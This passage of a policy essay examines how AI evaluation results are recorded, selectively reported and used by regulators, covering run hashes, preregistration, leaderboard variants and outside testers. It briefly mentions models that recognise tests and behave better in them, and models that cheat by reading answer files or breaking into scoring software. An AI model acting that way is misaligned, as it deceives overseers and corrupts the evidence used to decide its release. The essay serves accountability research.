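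They also recommend data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping no more data than necessary. This can conflict with the need for a complete run record. For an official evaluation, it would be better to keep everything and restrict who can read it.

Somebody still has to hold the full record. The main candidates are the developer, the evaluator, the regulator and an escrow agent (a neutral firm that stores material and releases it only under agreed conditions).

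| Keeper | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Already has the model, the staff and the storage | Can delete or rewrite unwelcome results, and sees the test questions |
| Evaluator | Understands the test and can protect its questions | May have weak security or little money, and may close |
| Regulator | Can demand records and is likely to last | Attracts spies, and may keep the results secret for political reasons |
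| Escrow agent | Has no stake in the score, and can store files it can't read | Costs money, and needs clear rules on who can open the files |

The developer is the practical choice to store the records of its own tests. It should send the root hash of each run record to the regulator as soon as the run ends. If the regulator asks for the transcripts two years later, it can use the hash to check whether any have been changed or are missing. The hash can't restore a missing transcript, so the developer would still need a legal duty to keep the files.

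For outside tests, the evaluator should keep the record and give an encrypted copy to an escrow agent. The developer and the regulator would each hold the root. The evaluator and the regulator could each hold half of the decryption key, so that neither could open the escrow copy alone. An emergency rule would have to cover cases where one of them refused to cooperate or no longer existed. This arrangement is probably too elaborate for an ordinary benchmark, but reasonable for a test that decides whether a model goes on general sale.

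Different parts of the record can have different retention periods. The root reveals nothing useful on its own, so the regulator can keep it indefinitely. Transcripts need to be kept for longer than the model is in use, in case someone has to check the decision. The keeper may have to delete personal information sooner. With a Merkle tree, the keeper can delete one transcript but leave its code in place, and the other 249 will still match the root. An auditor will see that a transcript is missing but won't know why, so the keeper should record the reason for the deletion and who approved it.

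## How unreported runs distort the results that are reported

Tamper-evident records protect the runs that a developer enters in them, but they can't reveal a run that the developer leaves out. Selective reporting means running several tests and reporting only those with the wanted result. Each reported score may be accurate and fully recorded, but it still misleads the reader, because scores vary by chance from run to run and the developer has picked one that happened to give the wanted result.

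### The lowest of five runs

The hypothetical developer must restrict its model if it solves 10 or more of the 50 cyber tasks. Suppose the model truly solves 22% of such tasks. It then averages 11 per run, so the developer ought to restrict it. If every task is a separate 22% chance, the probability of solving exactly k tasks in one run is

P(k) = C(50, k) × 0.22^k × 0.78^(50−k)

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 50. Adding up the probabilities for k = 0 to 9 gives about 0.31. A developer that does one run and reports it honestly therefore has a 31% chance of a score that allows general release.

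Each run has about a 0.69 chance of reaching ten, so the chance that five independent runs all reach ten is 0.69⁵, or about 0.15. At least one of the five will therefore fall below ten about 85% of the time. Different reporting rules would lead to very different decisions from the same five runs.

| What the developer reports | Chance that it is below ten |
|---|---|
| The first run | 31% |
| The lowest of five runs | 85% |
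| The average of five runs | 20% |
| The highest of five runs | 0.3% |

Unreported runs can distort results without anyone intending to deceive. An engineer who sees a score of eleven may suspect a fault in the harness and rerun the test, but accept a nine without checking. Even one such rerun raises the chance of getting a score below ten from 31% to 53%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs on the same tasks aren't quite independent, because the model may always solve some tasks and never solve others. In the extreme case, it solves the same tasks in every run, so all five scores are identical. The chance of a score below ten then stays at 31% however often the developer repeats the test, because it depends only on whether the designers happened to choose a hard set of tasks. Averaged over all the sets they might have chosen, the chance that the lowest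 of five scores is below ten lies between 31% and 85%.

For one particular set of tasks, it can fall outside that range. If the model solves 20 of the tasks 55% of the time and never solves the other 30, it averages 11 solved tasks per run. A single run scores below ten about 25% of the time, and the lowest of five runs does so about 76% of the time. If the model instead always solves ten tasks and solves two more half the time, it also averages 11 but can never score below ten. An auditor can tell these cases apart only by comparing the results for each task across several runs.

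### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million comparisons involving 243 models on Chatbot Arena, the LMArena leaderboard where a customised version of Llama 4 reached second place. It found that some companies could test unreleased variants under anonymous names and publish only the score of the one they preferred. It counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, bringing its total to 43. The paper found none from academic laboratories.

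Chatbot Arena calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which an AI model of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). It estimates each AI model's strength from a sample of votes, so the estimate depends partly on luck. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the highest of several will be too high on average.

The size of the gain depends on how much the variants' scores differ. Singh and colleagues simulated variants averaging 1,200 points and found that testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so this gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. A summary box in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants, which can't come from the same simulation.

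LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose that spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and predicts that it will fade to zero as new users vote. Its figure appears to cover luck alone, while the simulation also allows for real differences between variants. LMArena also argues that a company that finds and releases the variant people like best has improved its product, which is a fair defence if the company releases the variant it tested.

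The researchers also tried the method with real votes. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where several of them work. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points in each direction, so LMArena is right that the gap is ordinary noise, but a company with many entries can exploit that noise. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, although their margins of error just overlapped.

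Unreported runs can also help a company train its models for the test. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on three mixtures of data. With no Arena data, it won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the leaderboard. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%, but its score on a general-knowledge benchmark fell slightly. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so the result may not carry over to the live leaderboard.

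They also disagree about whether the practice was secret. LMArena says it has had a public policy on unreleased models since March 2024 and that every developer could submit several variants. But in the same reply, it promised to state this explicitly in a future version of the policy, which suggests that the earlier text was unclear.

LMArena, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. As of October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is to mark the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. This goes further than its 2025 promise, which covered only companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, but the policy no longer specifies how many fresh votes are enough. Once the test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it or withhold the score. A developer that wants a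 score for an unreleased model at launch must confirm in writing that it will release the same model that was tested.

Singh and colleagues had asked the leaderboard to go further by permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena still lets companies test several variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately.

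New votes gradually remove the part of a score that came from luck. Safety tests run before release usually have no similar correction. If the hypothetical developer picks the lowest of five runs, that score will stay in the system card unless someone repeats the test.

### What system cards leave out

Selective reporting is harder to detect in system cards because the public can't see a company's internal runs. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

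Most of the other evidence concerns missing information. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little about why the companies had chosen the benchmarks they reported, or whether they had tested the model on others. Readers therefore can't rule out that the companies hid bad results, though the missing information doesn't show that they did.

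The choice of test can also hide a change, even if no one discards a run. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test that OpenAI used for its o3 model. OpenAI asked the model to pick a single correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress in an ability that had clearly improved. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so this is weak evidence of deliberate selection.

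The choice of comparison matters too. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry scores with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests. None of the three reports they studied, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusions.

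Those reports date from spring 2025, before researchers published the STREAM reporting standard, but a more recent review suggests that the problem persists. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic's card for overstating how far outsiders can verify its claims, and finds similar limitations in cards from OpenAI and Google.

### What happened with drug trials

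Medicine has dealt with the same problem for longer. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies had to register the trials they intended to use to support a drug's approval with the FDA and submit the results, so the agency had a list of trials that didn't depend on what journals published.

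The FDA had files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. It considered 38 of them positive, and all but one of these appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished, 11 appeared in articles that presented the outcome as positive, and three appeared as not positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials were presented as positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

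Many countries now require companies to register clinical trials in advance, but some sponsors still don't report the results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials whose results were due under US law. Sponsors reported 41% of them within the one-year deadline and had reported 64% at all. The law allows fines, but the FDA had not imposed any. A register can show which results are missing, but someone also has to follow up on them.

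### Registering a run before it starts

A developer could register its official runs in the same way, by depositing a dated plan with a regulator or another trusted outsider. Carro and colleagues, two of whom work at the European Commission's AI Office, propose that evaluators register their goals, design and plan before the test, then document and justify any departure from them. The STREAM standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, gives full credit only to reports that disclose whether their authors registered in advance what results would change the conclusion. The standard accepts either a public statement or one shared with a credible third party, so a developer can keep sensitive thresholds private.

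For the 50 cyber tasks, the plan would need to settle the questions that leave the most room for choice later.

| Question | Entry in the register |
|---|---|
| Which model? | The snapshot proposed for release; its hash follows when training ends |
| How many final runs? | Three, each on all 50 tasks |
| Which result counts? | The highest of the three |
| What follows? | Vetted customers only if the model solves ten or more tasks |
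| How does cheating count? | Reading a stray answer file is a failure; breaking into the scoring software is a success |
| What is a fault? | An outage at the host or a crash of the harness |
| Who decides that there was a fault? | An engineer who has not seen the scores |
| When is the report due? | Five business days after the last run, whatever the result |

Under this plan, if the runs are independent, a model that truly solves 22% of such tasks would escape restriction only about 3% of the time. A model that truly solves 15% averages only 7.5 tasks per run, but about half the time it would reach ten in at least one of three runs and be wrongly restricted. Registering the average instead would wrongly restrict the weaker model only about 6% of the time, but it would let the stronger one escape restriction about 25% of the time. Registering the highest score is better if a missed danger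 would do more harm than an unnecessary restriction, but either rule is better than choosing one after seeing the scores.

A registered run should become official when the harness sends the first task to the model, and from then on it has to appear in the report even if it never finishes. Otherwise the developer could stop each run as soon as the model solved its tenth task and claim the harness had failed, and every completed run would show nine or fewer solved tasks. The report should give an aborted run's partial score and the reason it stopped.

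If a genuine fault crashes some tasks, the developer can rerun them. If it spoils the whole run, the developer can replace that run but must still list the spoiled one. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) is an example of this kind of bookkeeping. Its researchers registered their rules, kept every negative result, and halted and re-derived four defective launches. They also logged 147 amendments, which is a lot, and a reader would need to check which ones came after the researchers had seen the relevant results.

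### Checking the number of runs

A model evaluation may involve only one engineer and a server, so a developer could run the test in secret, look at the score and then register the plan. This would be harder to hide in a drug trial, because the hospitals and patients know that it took place. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a solution for outside researchers. The research team first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their protocol and committed to a confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards, which turned out to be Grok 4.20. If they had no access to that model before registering, they couldn't have tested it in advance. A developer always has early access to its own model, but it could register the final test before the final snapshot exists.

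A reviewer can also compare the register with computing records. In the example, one run has 250 attempts of up to a million tokens each, so the three registered runs can use at most 750 million tokens. If the testing account shows two billion, that is enough for at least eight runs, and the developer has to explain the other five. They may have been harmless practice runs on other tasks, and the transcripts would show whether they were.

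This check works only if the developer tests in a separate account or on separate machines. A few extra runs would be invisible in the total computing use of a company that trains large models. An auditor would also need to search other accounts for the same tasks, because an engineer could run them elsewhere.

Access records give a better count of runs when an outside evaluator controls the tasks. If the tasks stay in the evaluator's harness or in trusted hardware, each run needs a new session, and the evaluator can count the sessions. The count is no longer reliable once the developer has a readable copy of the tasks. For tests that the developer designs, an outsider could supply new, similar tasks for the final runs, so that earlier secret runs would reveal less about the final score.

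### Room for exploration

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that only confirmatory runs, which test a stated claim by rules fixed beforehand, need registration, and that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the work as exploration. This is a reply to the common objection that registration would discourage exploratory testing, in which researchers change prompts and follow up surprises without knowing what they'll find. Exploratory testing matters for safety because it can reveal dangers that nobody knew to register a test for.

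*Aegix Pulse* (2026) shows how this can work in a small project, a system for generating personalised content. The researchers treated every case they had already examined as diagnostic. For the formal test, they fixed a new dataset, the scoring rules and a stopping point, and limited how many times they could modify the system. They kept all failed attempts. Once they had revealed the formal dataset, they could not tune a later version on it and then present the result as independent confirmation.

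In another objection, quoted in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Horton and colleagues wrote that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. The paper argues that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions and keep the one they like. The calculation for the cyber tasks supports this argument, since a developer that does ten runs has about a 98% chance of getting at least one score below ten if the runs are independent.

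Registration takes time. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites research in which scientists reported that it added stress and lengthened projects, but still recommended it. The paper also notes that AI research venues did not require registration. A sensible rule would require it only for the runs that decide a release, exempting most of a developer's daily testing.

A developer shouldn't use the separation between exploratory and registered runs to ignore what it finds while exploring. Suppose the model solves 14 tasks in an exploratory run with an unusual prompt, then nine in each of the three registered runs. The lower registered scores don't justify dismissing the exploratory result, because an attacker might find the same prompt. The developer should report that result, register a new test with the prompt, and delay the general release until the test is complete.

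## Whether unofficial or unlogged results can support a decision

The exploratory run in which the hypothetical developer's model solved 14 tasks was unofficial because no plan had named it as evidence for the release. But the developer has a full record of it, and anyone with the same snapshot and prompt can repeat it. Suppose the developer also did a registered run, reported nine solved tasks and then deleted the transcripts. That run was official, but nobody can now check whether the harness broke or the model cheated.

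Being unofficial and being unlogged are separate defects. Whether a result is official affects who has to respond to it, and how far anyone should believe it depends partly on the record. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs for their agent leaderboard, so a regulator could check its scores even though no known rule tied the leaderboard to a release decision.

A result with a confidential record is still logged. A regulator who can read the transcripts can judge the score and use it to support a decision. The same result can be of little use to a hospital choosing a supplier, because the hospital has to trust the developer's account of it.

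### Why a finding of danger needs less formality

One demonstration can establish a finding of danger when the finding is that something happened at least once, as it usually is. An example is that a model with a certain prompt broke into a certain server. Tests can't fully establish a finding of safety, however many are run, because it means that something won't happen whatever people try.

If an outsider sends a regulator a prompt and the resulting attack, the regulator's staff can run the prompt themselves. They don't need to know who the outsider is or whether that person kept a log, because they can record their own run. It also doesn't matter much if the outsider tried 200 other prompts that failed, since an attacker needs only one that works.

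Repeating a test that found no problems is much less informative. If the test was too easy to pass or the prompts were poor, a second run will probably find nothing either. A reader has to know what the testers tried and what they didn't think to try.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what a clean result takes for granted. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risk from AI. For an existing model, they identify three main assumptions:

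- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm. The 50 cyber tasks test whether it can exploit software, but not whether it can trick an employee into revealing a password.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real attack. This breaks down if the attack can succeed by a route that the tasks don't cover.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

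Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is a human attacker. Evaluators can study what attackers know and use a version of the model with fewer safeguards than the public version. The assumptions are much harder to justify when the danger is a model acting on its own, because it might notice a route that no person has considered. Forecasts about future models require further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to stop.

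They want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the case. They think development of a high-risk system should stop if tests show unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify the assumptions behind a result that shows no such danger. They believe many of these assumptions can't be justified well today, so their rule could halt a great deal of advanced AI development. Whether to accept the rule depends largely on who should bear the consequences of this uncertainty. A regulator who rejects the halt could still require developers to list their assumptions, which would take little work and would show where a safety claim is weakest.

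The argument that evidence of danger needs less formality has limits. For example, repeating Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 wouldn't have settled the dispute over how dangerous the exposed abilities were. A regulator would also have needed to compare them with what other models and ordinary security tools could do.

Rare behaviour is also hard to reproduce. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts on average, someone who repeats the test 10,000 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing it. The original transcript may then be the only evidence. It may also be the only evidence if the developer has withdrawn the model, as OpenAI had done with most of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack.

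### What a clean score is worth

A calculation shows how much an undisclosed choice of runs can weaken a clean result. Suppose the hypothetical developer's model has a true solve rate of either 22% or 10% on such cyber tasks, and a reader considers the two equally likely before seeing any test results. On 50 tasks, the model would solve an average of 11 at the higher rate and five at the lower. Assume that tasks and runs are independent, and that the reader knows how the developer chose which run to report but learns only whether that run's score was below ten.

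The stronger model scores below ten in about 31% of runs. The same calculation for the weaker model gives about 98%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that the model is the stronger one after one run below ten:

P(22% | below ten) = (0.5 × 0.31) / (0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.24

If the developer did five runs and reported only the lowest, the chance of a score below ten is about 85% for the stronger model and almost 100% for the weaker one. The probability that the model is the stronger one is then 0.85 / (0.85 + 1), or about 46%, so a reader who started at 50% has learned almost nothing. A reader who didn't know about the other four runs would use the single-run formula and get 24%, which would be far too reassuring.

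The same method works for alarming scores.

| What the reader learns | Chance if the model solves 22% | Chance if it solves 10% | New probability of 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One logged run scored below ten | 31% | 98% | 24% |
| The lowest of five runs was below ten | 85% | Almost 100% | 46% |
| One logged run scored ten or more | 69% | 2% | 97% |
| The highest of five runs was ten or more | 99.7% | 12% | 90% |

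With these figures, an outsider who reports only the most alarming of five runs still provides strong evidence, while a developer that reports only the most reassuring of the five provides hardly any.

Readers often don't know how the developer chose which run to report. A reader who thinks the developer is equally likely to have done one honest run or picked the lowest of five should arrive at about 37%. A complete record would remove that doubt, but an official label alone would not.

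The contrast between alarming and reassuring scores depends partly on the solve rates chosen. If the weaker model solves 18% of tasks instead of 10%, it often solves ten or more by luck. A single run with ten or more then raises the probability that the tested model is the stronger one from 50% to only a little over 60%. If that run is the highest of five, the probability is about 52%. Picking alarming runs can therefore mislead too. A finding of danger needs less formality mainly because other people can reproduce it.

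The record also matters because "below ten" doesn't give the actual score. With the original rates, five solved tasks in a single run would cut the probability that the model is the stronger one to about 8%. Nine would raise it to about 77%, because nine is much closer to the stronger model's average of 11 than to the weaker model's average of five. The developer's rule would still allow a general release after a score of nine, even though the model would probably be the more dangerous one. This is a good reason to have a safety margin and to reject a statement that a model stayed below its threshold if it doesn't include the score.

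The formula has no term for official status, so a university's run would count as much as the developer's if the university was equally competent and honest. If a university then ran 50 new tasks of the same kind, kept a full log and also got a score below ten, the probability would fall from 24% to about 9%.

### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud and Good Laboratory Practice

Drug and pesticide regulators have long relied on studies by laboratories that manufacturers own or pay. In the 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test (IBT) was the largest private laboratory in the United States. Rosner and Markowitz report in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* that it conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies for scores of companies, between 35% and 40% of all the tests done in the country's private laboratories. IBT had faked some of its work, and the scandal over its tests for the chemical company Monsanto led to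 convictions of employees from both firms.

In the 1970s, FDA inspectors found that some safety studies had not followed acceptable practice, so the agency could not always trust their data. It issued its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules in December 1978, and they took effect in June 1979. The rules apply to animal and laboratory studies, but not to human trials.

The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978) sets many requirements that resemble those of a good run record. Each study needs a written protocol. Staff who correct an entry must leave the original readable and add the reason, the date and a signature. A quality assurance unit, independent of the people doing the study, keeps a master list of all the laboratory's studies. Such a list would make it much harder for an AI developer to run an evaluation five times and report only one of the runs.

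A drug application can include a study done outside GLP, but the company has to disclose this and explain why, and FDA reviewers can decide what weight the study deserves. The rules are stricter for a laboratory that the FDA has disqualified. A study that begins after the disqualification can't support an application. The FDA may also presume that earlier studies are unacceptable and require the company to show that the laboratory's faults didn't affect them.

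A company can't use a disqualified laboratory's study to support a drug's approval, but it may still have to submit the results so that the FDA can see any evidence of harm. AI regulators could adopt the same rule for unlogged results, so that a developer couldn't use them to support a release but would have to report any that were alarming.

GLP has not ended fraud, and it doesn't make a study well designed. In a letter to the European Food Safety Authority, ENSSER, a European network of scientists, objects that GLP does not guarantee scientific quality. It cites the fraud at IBT and a later one at Craven Laboratories in the 1990s, and complains that governments responded afterwards with a quality-management system instead of making testing independent. The letter gets the order of events slightly wrong, since the FDA's GLP rules were more than a decade old when the Craven case became public.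 This strengthens the objection, because the second fraud happened in an industry that already knew about GLP.

In the dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics and the linings of food cans, academic scientists complained that the FDA relied heavily on a few industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) and gave little weight to many university studies that reported effects at low doses. University laboratories often work outside GLP because its paperwork is expensive and their methods are new. The first audience for the rules was also mostly industrial. According to the FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979), 149 sponsors' laboratories and 68 contract laboratories sent people to three introductory sessions, but only 19 university laboratories did.

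Regulators preferred GLP studies because an inspector can trace their figures back to the raw data. It would be a mistake, though, to treat compliance with GLP as a substitute for judging a study's quality. An AI regulator that considered only official tests would make the same mistake. Kirgis and colleagues, outside researchers with no official role, found faults in half the tasks of an airline benchmark, and such a regulator would have had to ignore their findings.

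### How companies respond to outside findings

Outside evaluators can produce sound evidence that has no effect. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined what happened after evaluators reported problems. It collected 449 reports, containing 1,120 distinct findings, that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

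The researchers classified 211 of the findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly.

To count as responding, a company had to describe a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and publicly credit the finding for it. A company that quietly fixed a flaw would count as not having responded. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of how many dangers remain, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company quietly fixed a flaw or neglected it.

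Governments did little more. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented influence on policy, and only one of those involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, company responses, repairs and follow-up checks.

A law could require developers to respond to outside test results without making every outside test official. It might give them 30 days to answer any report that names the model, includes the prompt and output, and describes a risk covered by the developer's framework. The developer could reply that the finding was wrong, but it would have to explain why. Developers would probably object that they'd receive hundreds of poor reports. Requiring each report to include a working example would remove many of them, and one reply could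 cover duplicates.

Much of the present evaluation system depends on the developers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and classified 68% as internal. The same few outside groups appear in several developers' cards, and some of these groups get money from companies whose models they help evaluate. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) attributes the companies' influence to their control of data, logs and model access. That control lets them largely decide what to test, who tests it and what becomes public.

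*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes testing by the developer, by a contractor and by people independent of both. Independent researchers are more numerous, so they can cover more uses, and they can react quickly to a new problem. A regulator that listened only to contractors with formal access would lose these advantages.

### Contracts and safe harbours

Some independent testers may break a contract by testing a model. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers in their study of silent updates have terms of service that could restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, which they might be able to apply to benchmarking.

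Most researchers who measure a model's refusal rate aren't building a competitor, and a court might not apply the broader clauses to them. But a university may decide not to take the risk. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under a clause of this kind, and news reports at the time described benchmarking as one of Anthropic's concerns. That dispute was between two rivals, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic.

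Cohere is open about its own tests but restrictive about other people's. Together AI, one of the hosts in the study, also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

Testing for dangerous behaviour carries a further risk because it usually means trying to make a model break the developer's usage rules. A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot to assess a security threat could lose an account or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for better protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven large developers and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection, though some policies may have changed since then.

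These restrictions can also make the evidence worse. A tester who fears a ban has a reason to use a false name, keep few logs and publish few details. The company can then dismiss the result as anonymous and impossible to check.

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects people who meet certain conditions. A legal safe harbour would stop a developer from suing a good-faith researcher, and a technical one would stop it from suspending the researcher's account. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted both kinds, along with more standard methods. The usual model is software security, where many companies promise not to pursue people who report flaws responsibly. The US Justice Department also has its own safeguards for such research.

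Abraham and Bucknall propose that regulators create a narrow safe harbour for governance, auditing and academic work. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the developer within a fixed period. It would be better to allow notification after the test, because a developer that knew beforehand could recognise the researcher's account and treat its requests differently.

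Under a safe harbour, a criminal caught trying to extract instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. The safe harbour could deal with this by requiring participants to save their transcripts and deliver dangerous material only to the developer or a government institute. The saved transcripts would also serve as run records, so more unofficial results would be logged. But a ban on commercial purposes would exclude paid evaluation firms and customers such as the law school that nearly signed away its right to test a product. Customers need a right to test what they buy, whether or not their purpose is commercial.

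### When official, logged tests mislead

An official, fully documented test can still support the wrong decision. *Under the radar?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, concluded that evaluations alone can't establish that a model, or a product built from it, is safe for people in real conditions. It recommended using them alongside incident reports, monitoring after release and codes of practice. Companies have since lost a little of their control over testing in the EU, but the conclusion still holds.

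Evaluation is also getting harder as the systems become more complicated. Anka Reuel told NPR that researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. More things can change the result when the test covers a whole system instead of a single model, and more still when several agents work together. A test of one isolated agent could not have shown how the agents in the Hugging Face incident would work together.

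Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them than in use.

Limited access is a more ordinary reason for a misleading result. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators with little access, information or time produce less rigorous work that deserves less confidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most outside evaluators have not seen the developers' live internal systems. They may test a finished model thoroughly without learning whether the company's monitoring would detect a thief or an escaping agent. The system card can then accurately report that outsiders found no problem, and readers may think the outsiders examined the whole company.

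Some critics think evaluation regimes do more harm than good. In their view, the regimes let a company continue until someone else proves that its model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove that its work is safe. They also argue that evaluators who depend on companies for access help make those companies look responsible, and draw money and talent away from campaigns for stricter laws.

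The argument about the burden of proof is right for much of the United States, where developers usually decide on release themselves. The claim that evaluations have no effect is less convincing. The US government took Fable 5 off the market after an outside test, though the Belfer Center's count suggests that such action is very rare. Stricter laws would also need skilled testers and agreed testing methods. A law that required developers to prove safety would have to define what counts as proof, and that definition would almost certainly include evaluations.

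OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is fairly modest about outside tests, describing them as additional evidence for claims about what models can do and how well safeguards work. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders still lack reliable ways to judge whether a developer's claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. Running more official tests would help only if outsiders could rigorously examine the results.

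### Matching the evidence to the decision

A decision needs more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model to everyone would do ten times as much harm as needlessly restricting a safe one. Restricting the model then has the lower expected harm whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the example with two possible models, a single logged run below ten leaves that probability at 24%, so the developer should still restrict the model. A second clean run by the university lowers it to about 9%, close to the point where either choice would be reasonable. If the result is instead the lowest of five undisclosed runs, the probability is 46%, far too high for a general release.

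An inquiry is much less burdensome than a restriction. If missing a real danger would do 100 times as much harm as a needless inquiry, a regulator should open an inquiry once the probability of danger reaches about 1%. This ratio is invented, and officials would disagree about the real one, but the example shows why one standard of evidence can't suit every decision.

In the following table, the middle column describes existing law, and the right-hand column is an argument about what decision-makers should require.

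| Decision | What the law provides | What evidence should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | The EU's AI Office may test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel | A specific, credible report, even if it is unofficial and has no log |
| Restrict a model urgently | The European Commission may order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show a breach | A demonstration that a second party has repeated, with a comparison to weaker models |
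| Release a model | EU law requires evaluation of models with systemic risk; California requires developers to follow their published frameworks | Registered and fully logged runs, a link to the released snapshot, and a defence of the assumptions |
| Impose a penalty | The Commission must let the developer reply and see the file; California can seek up to $1 million per violation | A complete record that both sides can examine |

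A regulator can open an inquiry based on a user's account of a dangerous answer, even without a transcript, because the purpose of the inquiry is to find out whether the account is true. The AI Office could begin by asking the developer for its logs, which may include the conversation that the user did not save.

An urgent restriction can do a lot of damage if the finding is wrong. Customers lose a product, and defenders may lose a tool they use against attacks. The regulator should therefore repeat the demonstration first, which might take a day or two if it already has access to the model. It should also set an end date, so that the restriction lapses unless a fuller test supports it. If the behaviour is too rare or too dangerous to repeat, the regulator will have to rely on the original transcript, and the case for an independent copy is strongest then.

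In a release decision, unofficial results should be able to count against the model, whether they come from outsiders or from the developer's own exploratory runs. Unofficial clean results can count in the model's favour if they have full records. An unlogged clean result should not reduce the estimated risk, because a reader can't tell what the tester tried or left out.

A penalty needs the most complete evidence, since it punishes past conduct and there is usually time to collect the records. A prompt that reveals a dangerous ability may show that the model is unsafe, but it doesn't show that the developer broke a rule. California would have to compare the developer's conduct with the framework the developer published, and the Commission would have to identify a duty under the AI Act. An auditor could help with this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that Illinois's SB 315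 requires large developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with its rules.

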